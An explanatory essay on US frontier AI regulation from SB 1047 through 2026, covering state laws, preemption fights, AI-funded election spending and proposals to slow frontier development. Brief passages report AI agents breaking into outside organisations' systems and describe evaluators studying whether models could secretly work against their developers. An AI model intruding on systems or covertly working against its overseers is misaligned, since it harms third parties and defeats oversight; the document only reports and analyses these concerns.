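State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered AI models that took more than 10^26 calculations and $100 million of computing power to train. Its purpose was to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. Under the final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a developer would have had to:

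- write a safety protocol before training a model, follow it, and publish a version without trade secrets
- be able to shut down the model and all the copies it controlled
- hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026
- report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours
- let employees report dangers to the state without retaliation

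If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the developer could owe up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 per cent for later violations. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the limits would have been $100 million and $300 million. The bill also required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who could train such a model and be able to cut off their access. Google and Microsoft therefore had reason to worry about their cloud businesses as well as their own models.

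Most developers opposed the bill. ThePrint reported that Meta warned the bill would make California a worse place to develop AI, and that OpenAI wanted the federal government to regulate instead. Start-ups and their investors, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, also fought the bill, although few start-ups could spend $100 million on a model. Many start-ups built products on models that Meta let anyone download, and they feared that Meta would stop releasing these models if it could be liable for what others did with them.

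Three campaign groups, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, worked on the bill with Wiener and supported it. After the veto, they issued a joint statement, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). Elon Musk also supported the bill, although it would have covered his own company, xAI. Scientists were divided. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, were in favour, while Fei-Fei Li of Stanford thought the bill would hurt universities and open research. Some Democrats in Congress also opposed it. In a letter to the Assembly's speaker, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote that the bill had "substantial problems" even after late amendments.

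Anthropic took a position between the two sides, offering to support the bill if lawmakers amended it. They adopted many of its suggestions, including one to reserve the largest fines for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. Anthropic (2024) then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that it was not certain. A company that expects to be regulated can gain a lot by negotiating over the details, and Anthropic got a bill that would cost it less without fully endorsing it.

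The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected in his veto message (Newsom, 2024) that a threshold based on size could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and thought a California-only law might be warranted if Congress did nothing. CalChamber (2024), the state's main business lobby, thanked him for the veto.

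### What SB 53 dropped and kept

Newsom asked a group of academics, including Fei-Fei Li, to study how the state should regulate frontier AI. Their report, published in June 2025, recommended more transparency and whistleblower protections. Wiener used it to expand SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December, after negotiating amendments that brought it close to SB 53.

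| | SB 1047 (California, vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (California, signed in 2025) | RAISE Act (New York, signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Threshold** | More than 10^26 calculations and $100 million of computing power | More than 10^26 calculations, with heavier duties for developers earning over $500 million a year | Close to SB 53 after the amendments |
| **Main duties** | Safety protocol, ability to shut down, yearly audit, incident reports within 72 hours, no release at unreasonable risk | Published safety framework, incident reports usually within 15 days, whistleblower protection | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours |
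| **Largest fines** | 10% of the cost of computing power, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| **Backers** | Campaign groups, Musk, some scientists, and Anthropic with reservations | Campaign groups and Anthropic | Campaign groups, and later OpenAI and Anthropic |
| **Opponents** | Google, Meta, OpenAI, investors and business groups | Business groups | Business groups and some investors |

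SB 53 has no shutdown requirement, no outside audit and no general ban on releasing a dangerous model. It also dropped SB 1047's large fines and liability for damages, which had worried developers. A company that violated SB 1047 while training a $1 billion model could have owed a fine 100 times the maximum under SB 53.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the legislature passed it. Meta called it a positive step, and OpenAI welcomed it after Newsom signed it, mainly because it might lead to a common national approach. Business groups such as CalChamber still opposed it. SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 calculations, so Newsom's objection to regulating by size does not explain why he signed this bill. The expert report and another year without a federal law probably helped, but the most obvious change was that the bill now required much less of the companies.

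SB 53 also required little extra work from the largest developers, because many of them already published safety frameworks. Sixteen companies had promised to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the law made it harder for any of them to back out. A careful developer could benefit even if its own behaviour did not change, since a competitor could no longer save time by quietly abandoning its framework.

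The New York legislature's version of the RAISE Act would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million after that. Governor Hochul's amendments removed the ban and cut the fines by 90%. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### Adding auditors

Outside audits, which California had dropped, soon returned to state legislation. The Illinois measure SB 315 requires annual independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). In September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 with the support of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California* (2026).

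Both California bills had started in 2025 as plans for outside oversight. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state. SB 813 would have let the state approve private organisations to certify developers, who would then have had some protection from lawsuits. This protection could be a valuable club benefit, but if certificates were easy to get, it would also shield careless companies.

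Like the companies that sell DNA screening, auditors could become a lobby for keeping the rules. But if a developer chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. Audits may also do little if they mainly check procedures, as they did in Responsible Care.

### Do the laws protect large developers from competition?

Critics suspect that large developers support these laws because they already comply with them and their competitors do not. If so, the developers are raising their rivals' costs, as in the example of the two machine makers. The developers' defenders reply that the thresholds exempt small companies and that the laws still restrict large ones.

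The thresholds protect most start-ups. Suppose the full set of duties costs $5 million a year. A company with $50 million in revenue would be exempt from the heavier ones. A company just above the $500 million threshold would pay 1 per cent of its revenue, and one with $20 billion would pay 0.025 per cent. The burden is heaviest on a company that has just become large, but 1 per cent of revenue is unlikely to stop it from growing. A revenue threshold can also exempt too much, because a well-funded laboratory could train a very powerful model, sell almost nothing, and avoid the heavier duties.

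The history of SB 1047 is better evidence against the critics' theory. If large developers had mainly wanted to burden competitors, the costlier bill should have suited them better, but Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it. They accepted regulation only when it became cheap to comply with. It seems more likely that they wanted the weakest rule the public would tolerate. Anthropic fits the critics' theory somewhat better, because it supported stronger rules than its competitors did and had already published its own framework in 2023. But it had also warned about AI's dangers for years, so its support could reflect conviction, commercial advantage or both.

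Whether the laws restrict large developers depends on enforcement. Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI denied it. Outsiders could make this accusation only because OpenAI had published commitments they could compare with its conduct. But a developer can rewrite its framework if it publishes and explains the change, so the law works better against secret lapses than against a company that openly lowers its standards.

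Early research on regulatory capture in AI also suggests that weak rules are a greater concern than rules that keep out competitors. For Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, researchers interviewed 17 experts from universities, government and civil society. The experts worried most that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that put too much emphasis on some goals at the expense of others. They described several ways in which companies exert influence:

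| Method | Interviews that mentioned it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, for example by steering discussion away from some problems | 15 |
| Lobbying and other direct advocacy | 13 |
| Influencing academic research | 10 |
| Controlling what information officials receive | 9 |

Wei and colleagues count influence as capture only if it leads to a policy that harms the public interest. By this definition, Anthropic's amendments to SB 1047 were not automatically capture, since they may have improved the bill. They also point out that companies sometimes accuse others of capture when doing so serves their own interests. The study's main limitation is that it records the views of a small group of experts, none of them speaking for the industry.

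The newest attempt to count cases has a larger sample. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) examined 100 news articles and found 249 instances of methods that can lead to capture. The most common involved shaping public debate and evading or contesting existing laws. The argument that regulation stifles innovation came up especially often. But the count depends on what journalists choose to report, and the researchers acknowledge that it does not measure how much capture occurs. Nobody has yet compared what frontier AI laws would have required with and without industry lobbying.

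### The campaign to override state laws

One of the possible forms of capture in Wei and colleagues' study is a poor federal policy that overrides better state ones. Since 2025, the White House, many Republicans in Congress and much of the technology industry have tried to limit state AI laws:

| Date | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | A ten-year ban on state AI laws, in a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
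| November 2025 | Another attempt to stop states from enforcing AI laws | Congress left it out of the annual defence bill |
| December 2025 | An executive order that threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of some broadband money | States kept passing laws |
| June 2026 | A House draft with a three-year override | 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against a three-year freeze |
| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act, with an override for certain duties of AI developers | One of its sponsors is rewriting it |

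Republican lawmakers made a second attempt to preempt state enforcement of AI laws (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). In a June draft, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed preempting state laws for three years. A safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

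The industry argues that companies need a single set of rules. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), says that conflicting requirements are especially expensive for small businesses (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). His group counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It also estimated that overriding state AI laws with federal rules would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. But nearly all of that is extra tax revenue from an expected rise in AI use, and the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

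The complaint about differing state laws is still reasonable. Suppose a developer pays $4 million a year to comply with one state's law. Each additional state adds $0.2 million if it copies that law and $3 million if it writes different rules. Complying in ten states then costs $5.8 million if the laws match and $31 million if they all differ. Even a company that supports every one of those laws would want them to match. But states can match their laws by copying one another, as New York largely did, without a federal override. A company that also wants weaker rules can make the same argument about cost, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company wants only matching rules or weaker ones too.

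Forty state attorneys general from both parties opposed the ten-year ban, and 36 opposed the second attempt. They enforce many of these state laws and would have lost both power and a way to protect their residents. The executive order could not cancel state laws alone, as the privacy group EPIC has argued, but the threat of lawsuits may have had some effect. Colorado's 2024 AI law covered decisions such as hiring, not catastrophic risks. After xAI and the Justice Department sued, the state replaced it with a weaker law before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuits were probably not the only reason, since the governor had doubts about the original law from the start.

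Republicans were also divided. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who had worked at Google, proposed a law with thresholds much like those in SB 53. It cleared a committee without dissent. But in February 2026 the White House told the state senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia defeated a sitting state senator in a primary that June and plans to bring the bill back. Opposing the White House on AI evidently did not end his career, though a single primary doesn't show that Republican voters wanted the law.

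### Two political networks and one primary

Two networks of political committees have fought over AI regulation. Leading the Future wants light federal rules that override state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the founders of Andreessen Horowitz gave Leading the Future $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has support from Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First on the condition that none of it went towards elections.

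Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the 2026 elections, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The writer Molly White's tracker, which covers only House and Senate seats, gives a lower total of $79 million.

Olson's theory would predict that donors with billions of dollars at stake would outspend a scattered public. They would have done so easily if Public First had relied on small donations. Instead, people connected to one developer helped fund the public's side. This money gave campaigners far more influence but also made them partly dependent on a company that the rules would cover.

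The most expensive contest was the June primary for a House seat in New York City. One candidate was Alex Bores, a Democratic state lawmaker who had co-written the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. By Sledge's count, the race accounted for 42 per cent of the two networks' primary spending. OpenAI's president was helping to defeat Bores even though the company had by then expressed support for the final RAISE Act. The spending against Bores was probably meant to scare other politicians out of writing stricter laws.

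Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the campaign removed Bores without replacing him with an opponent of regulation. It also caused trouble among Leading the Future's donors. OpenAI employees protested, and Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, later said he would not give again. OpenAI's employees had more power than most voters because the company would find it hard to replace them.

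### The November 2026 elections

Both networks became more cautious after the primaries. In late October, Sledge found that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Committees linked to Leading the Future then spent $4.8 million backing Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina who lost. Guardrails Alliance, a smaller group that wants stricter rules, spent more than $1 million against one Democrat and one Republican, who both lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

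Leading the Future supported 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 won, while Public First supported 17, of whom 10 won. These figures are a poor measure of the networks' influence, because many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, describes the cryptocurrency industry's similar habit of backing likely winners to improve its record and reward its friends. Spending money on a candidate also does not guarantee that the candidate will agree with the donors. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million to support Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida, but he ended up supporting state AI rules that its donors opposed.

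Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who co-wrote Colorado's original AI law, both won House seats with Public First's help. They may well have won without it, since Democrats did well almost everywhere. Two-thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, and 56 per cent in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Voters also passed about 40 local measures to restrict data centres.

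Data centres probably did more than safety laws to organise the public. A data centre affects particular towns, where people worry about their electricity bills and can meet to oppose it, while a catastrophe caused by AI is hard to picture and could harm anyone. Opposition to data centres gave politicians a reason to fear voters as well as donors. But voters who dislike data centres do not necessarily want annual audits of frontier models, so Congress could respond to their anger without passing a safety law.

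### What the new Congress could pass

The FRONTIER Act is the leading federal bill. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill as introduced covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations and requires safety frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. The duties vary by the developer's size. The bill would stop states from adding their own developer requirements on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, which make up most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. States could still protect children and regulate how other companies use AI.

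On 19 November Trahan proposed turning the override into a federal minimum, which would replace weaker state laws but leave those with stronger protections in place. She also wants audits and disclosure when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

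Trahan's version would help show whether companies that ask for one national standard mainly want consistency or weaker rules. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, suggests that a federal law match the strongest state protections, so that states have little reason to add to it. A company that mainly wants consistency could accept such a law, while one that mainly wants weaker rules would oppose it and keep asking for a federal override of state laws.

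Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would need at least four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes required to overcome a filibuster. If President Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even with every Democrat in favor, supporters would need 11 Republican senators and 31 or fewer House Republicans. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new caucus on AI safety, but that is far from a veto-proof majority. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it would take work away from their committees.

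If Congress passes nothing, AI companies will still face state regulation. The voluntary accord that leading developers signed at the White House in September has no legal force, so it does not change this. In November, Democrats won full control of six more state governments, as well as attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Developers can therefore expect more state laws and more officials willing to enforce them. Having no federal law is now worse for developers than it was in 2025, which may persuade some to accept a stronger federal law.

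## The 2026 proposals to slow frontier AI together

State laws such as SB 53 make frontier developers publish safety plans, but a developer that follows its plan can still improve its models as fast as it likes. In 2026, some leaders and more than a thousand employees of these companies began to argue that the speed itself might be dangerous. They wanted a way to slow down together, because a competitor would probably overtake any company that slowed down alone.

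### Why nobody wants to slow down first

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of new technology, asked every AI developer to stop training new models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no developer paused, as Felstead notes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026). None could be confident that the others would pause too.

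Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the top American AI developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A company with a three-month lead would lose nearly half of it by waiting six weeks.

Suppose two equal developers would each earn $50 billion from their next models if they finished at the same time. If only one slows down, the faster developer earns $80 billion and the slower one $20 billion. Rushing also raises the chance of an accident so bad that neither developer earns anything.

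| Situation | Chance of an accident | A's average earnings | B's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 5% | $47.5 billion | $47.5 billion |
| A slows down, B rushes | 15% | $17 billion | $68 billion |
| Both rush | 20% | $40 billion | $40 billion |

Each company earns more by rushing whatever the other does, so both rush and end up with less than if both had slowed down. The result changes if they think accidents are much more likely. If they put the chance of an accident at 50 per cent when one company rushes and 60 per cent when both do, B would average $40 billion by rushing alone, less than the $47.5 billion it would get if both slowed down. But if A rushed, B would get $20 billion by rushing too and $10 billion by slowing down. Each company is then willing to slow down if it can be sure the other will.

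In mid-2026, AI agents broke into outside organisations' computer systems, which made companies worry more about a serious accident. That made a deal to slow down more attractive, but each company still needed a way to check on the others.

### What the proposals ask for

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. The signers included chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The letter is not binding. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the signers want mechanisms for future use and are not calling for a slowdown now.

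Amodei went further in September. He was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build the next generation of models, which then do the same job faster. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he proposed three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer would give outside experts the kind of access an employee has, so they could check whether it keeps its safety promises.
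- **Democratic coordination.** Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify them. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

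Anthropic committed only to the first step. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon promised the same access. Elon Musk of xAI replied "Dario is right" but did not commit to any policy, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes.

The White House accord of 29 September has more signatories but less demanding commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of the results. The document is one page long and voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). None of its four layers of oversight limits how fast a company can develop AI.

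On 30 November Amodei outlined a possible law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains the two parts that would affect the speed of AI development. A developer could not use a much more capable new model to build its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. Regulators could also block a model that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei did not propose values for these thresholds, which would largely determine how strict the law was.

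### What each group would gain or lose

Most groups have reasons on both sides:

| Group | Reasons to support a joint slowdown | Reasons to resist it |
|---|---|---|
| Leading developers | Less risk of a disaster, and less pressure from close competitors | Later sales, and a chance for outsiders to overtake them |
| Developers that are behind | Time to catch up if only the leaders slow down | Rules that keep them behind |
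| Chip makers | Less risk of an accident that turns the public against AI | Probably slower growth in orders |
| Employees | Less fear of what they are building | Shares in their companies might be worth less |
| Scientists | More time to study current models, and work as evaluators | Possible limits on their own research |
| Campaign groups | A step towards stronger rules | A weak deal might reduce support for a ban |
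| US government | Fewer dangerous accidents | Fear of losing its lead over China |
| China | Fewer dangerous accidents, and time to catch up | Rules that could preserve the American lead |

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, signed the accord, but the accord requires a chip maker to give up very little. A slowdown that reduced demand for chips would be a harder test of Nvidia's support.

Critics of Amodei's plan concentrate on the first row. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that only large, established companies could afford to comply with the proposed rules, so new competitors would fail. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, objects instead that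 Amodei pays too little attention to who would control the officials with the power to stop a model.

Amodei's proposed law would apply only to frontier developers, which weakens the complaint that it would hurt small companies. It might still hurt a large company that is trying to catch up, such as Meta. A rule that made every frontier developer wait would protect the leader from a competitor willing to take more risks. But Anthropic's own waiting period covers only models that advance the frontier. If the law used the same test, the leading company would bear most of the burden, so a cartel would have little reason to want it.

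Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the White House accord "a significant positive step", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The accord lets each company set its own pace, so supporting it did not commit Meta to slowing down. Companies have good reason to hold back a risky model when they would suffer most of the damage themselves, but less when it would fall on other people.

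President Trump rejected a slowdown. The New Indian Express reports that he called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when business leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Stigler's work suggests that they seek regulation they expect to profit from. Trump also said that "whoever wins AI, wins". If he is right, no share of the benefits could make up for coming second, which is the opposite of Drexler's argument about abundance.

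Some campaigners think Amodei's plan does too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban "superintelligent" AI permanently. The bill's supporters have no reason to defend a 60-day waiting period if they think the model should never exist. They could still help Amodei indirectly, because a developer might accept the waiting period to avoid a ban.

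### Can competitors lawfully agree to slow down?

American antitrust law may forbid the deal that would work best. The Sherman Act bans companies from making agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but Felstead explains that they treat a few kinds as illegal whatever the reason. An agreement between competitors to limit output is one of the clearest examples, and a joint pause in developing new products closely resembles one.

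A court might not accept safety as an excuse even if it weighed the benefits. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI companies could argue that a catastrophe would harm millions of people who never bought anything from them, but their lawyers would still have to warn them about years of lawsuits and damages of three times the loss.

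Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett describe four ways to organise a pause in *Coordinated Pausing*. In each one, a model that turns out to have dangerous capabilities triggers the pause. Felstead's analysis suggests the following legal risks:

| Version | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
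| Joint agreement | Developers promise one another to pause under certain conditions | High |
| Shared auditor | Each developer signs a contract with the same auditor, and all pause if one model fails | Lower than for a direct agreement, but still serious |
| Law | The government requires tests and pauses | Very low |

The voluntary version is legally safe, but it leaves the companies in the same position as in 2023. The joint agreement is more useful because it includes firm promises, inspection and penalties, but these are also good evidence of an illegal restraint of trade. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that fear of antitrust scrutiny may discourage companies from even less ambitious cooperation, such as testing models together or sharing safety information.

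Amodei has asked for an antitrust waiver so that developers can agree on limits. A waiver would have to be narrow, since companies could also use meetings about safety to divide up customers or keep prices high. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop at certain thresholds, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring, but in June 2026 he considered one unlikely in the near term. American antitrust agencies were also reviewing their guidance on cooperation between competitors. New guidance could clarify what companies may do, but it would not bind state attorneys general.

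### Letting evaluators in

Anthropic and OpenAI have both let in outside evaluators since September, but on different terms. In October Anthropic gave six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's permission, though Anthropic can ask it to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of how Anthropic builds its models. METR can then tell readers about the removal and say whether it was justified.

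The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators published. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports. The companies have a legitimate concern about trade secrets, as drug makers did with the biological weapons protocol. An evaluator who learned how one developer trained its models could be very valuable to a competitor.

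OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months to study whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove findings merely because they are unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz praises the choice of evaluators but thinks the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised.

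Other events have also raised doubts about how independent the evaluators can be. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, the AI business of the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic pays for Faculty's work and already ran a joint business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Other evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should inspect a developer while doing other significant business with it. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on confidential information. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, employees may now be more nervous about speaking to evaluators.

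The other signatories of the accord have made less visible progress. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the accord does not name a common auditor or a standard way to test models, so each company can choose its own. By early December, only Anthropic and OpenAI appeared to have announced theirs.

### Could anyone verify a speed limit?

Amodei models his proposed limit on AI self-improvement on SALT, the Cold War arms talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap their missiles. The New Indian Express disputes the comparison because nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement the way satellites could count missiles. From the outside, a data centre training a new model looks the same as one answering users' questions.

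Embedded evaluators could overcome part of this difficulty because they work inside the company and could see, for example, whether engineers were using a new model to build its successor before the waiting period ended. They would also have to report violations quickly. If the main penalty for cheating is that competitors stop waiting too, a company caught after a week gains a week's head start, but one that goes undetected for four months may gain enough to stay ahead. Long assessments that report only at the end are therefore poorly suited to enforcing a speed limit, although they may be very good at finding safety problems.

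Rival governments are unlikely to give each other's experts this sort of access. Researchers who study how to verify AI agreements usually suggest starting with the chips. Governments could track where large numbers of chips are, look for data centres by their size and electricity use, and send inspectors to the largest ones. Tamper-resistant records could later show whether a group of chips had trained a large model. These checks are better at measuring how much computing power a developer uses than how efficiently the developer uses it. They could also expose secrets, and each government would have to trust that it had seen all the relevant chips and records.

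### Little reward for joining

Neither the accord nor Amodei's plan offers developers a strong club benefit. A company that slows down makes everyone a little safer, including competitors that don't slow down. Amodei relies partly on recruitment. He asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and he says this often makes those companies more interested in the practice. This may work well for inexpensive practices that employees care about, but it is much less likely to persuade a company to give up months of sales.

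Protection from lawsuits would be a larger reward, but Amodei opposes it. He wants developers to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they follow the new rules. This is better for potential victims, but it removes one of the easiest ways to attract developers that don't share his worries.

The government could offer quicker approval of new models instead. Export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks in 2026, and officials' concerns delayed the full release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to Fortune (2026). Companies might accept a predictable waiting period if it spared them sudden interruptions like these. So far the White House has not offered that exchange, and Vice President JD Vance has praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them, as Robles reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and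 industry accord* (2026).

### China and downloadable models

A waiting period shortens American developers' lead over China by less than the length of the wait, because they can keep working with their older models. If a new model would make research 50 per cent faster, a developer that waits 90 days to use it falls only 30 days behind schedule. With two such waits a year, and no change in China's pace, a six-month lead would last about three years. If the new model made research four times as fast, each wait would set the developer back about 68 days, and the lead would last only 16 months. The rule therefore shortens the lead most when AI is improving itself fastest, which is also when Amodei most wants the rule.

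Researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute built a mathematical model of a two-player race, according to The New Indian Express. In what they call "Subversion", the leader pauses and the follower speeds up to overtake it. In the model, this ends when the follower becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not when its chips are restricted. Amodei wants to slow American development while keeping tight controls on China's chips. The controls could still provide more time, but evidence about accidents might do more to change Beijing's mind.

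The first official response in China's press came from the state-run *Global Times*, which called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance, according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, an essay in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. Soviet leaders saw the Baruch Plan in much the same way.

Both governments nevertheless announced regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents after Trump and Xi Jinping met in late September. Washington calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and Beijing calls them the AI Dialogue. They planned the next exchange for November. That month Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States also expected to exchange ideas on how to test models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

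An incident channel is much easier to accept than a slowdown because neither country has to give up computing power, and both would benefit if a warning stopped them from mistaking an accident for an attack. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says each government would first need a way to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would have to agree on which ones to share. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that US-China relations allow.

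Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a problem for any agreement. A developer can stop publishing them but cannot recall copies that people already have. Users could keep improving those copies during a pause, with no evaluator watching. A slowdown among the leading companies would give open-weight models time to catch up, so those companies also have a commercial reason to want the models restricted. Regulators would have to judge the safety argument for restrictions separately from that motive.

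### Who has slowed down so far

Anthropic is the clearest example. It postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. It now waits 14 days before using newly trained models that advance the frontier to help with research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei calls such measures experiments, so Anthropic could drop them without breaking a promise.

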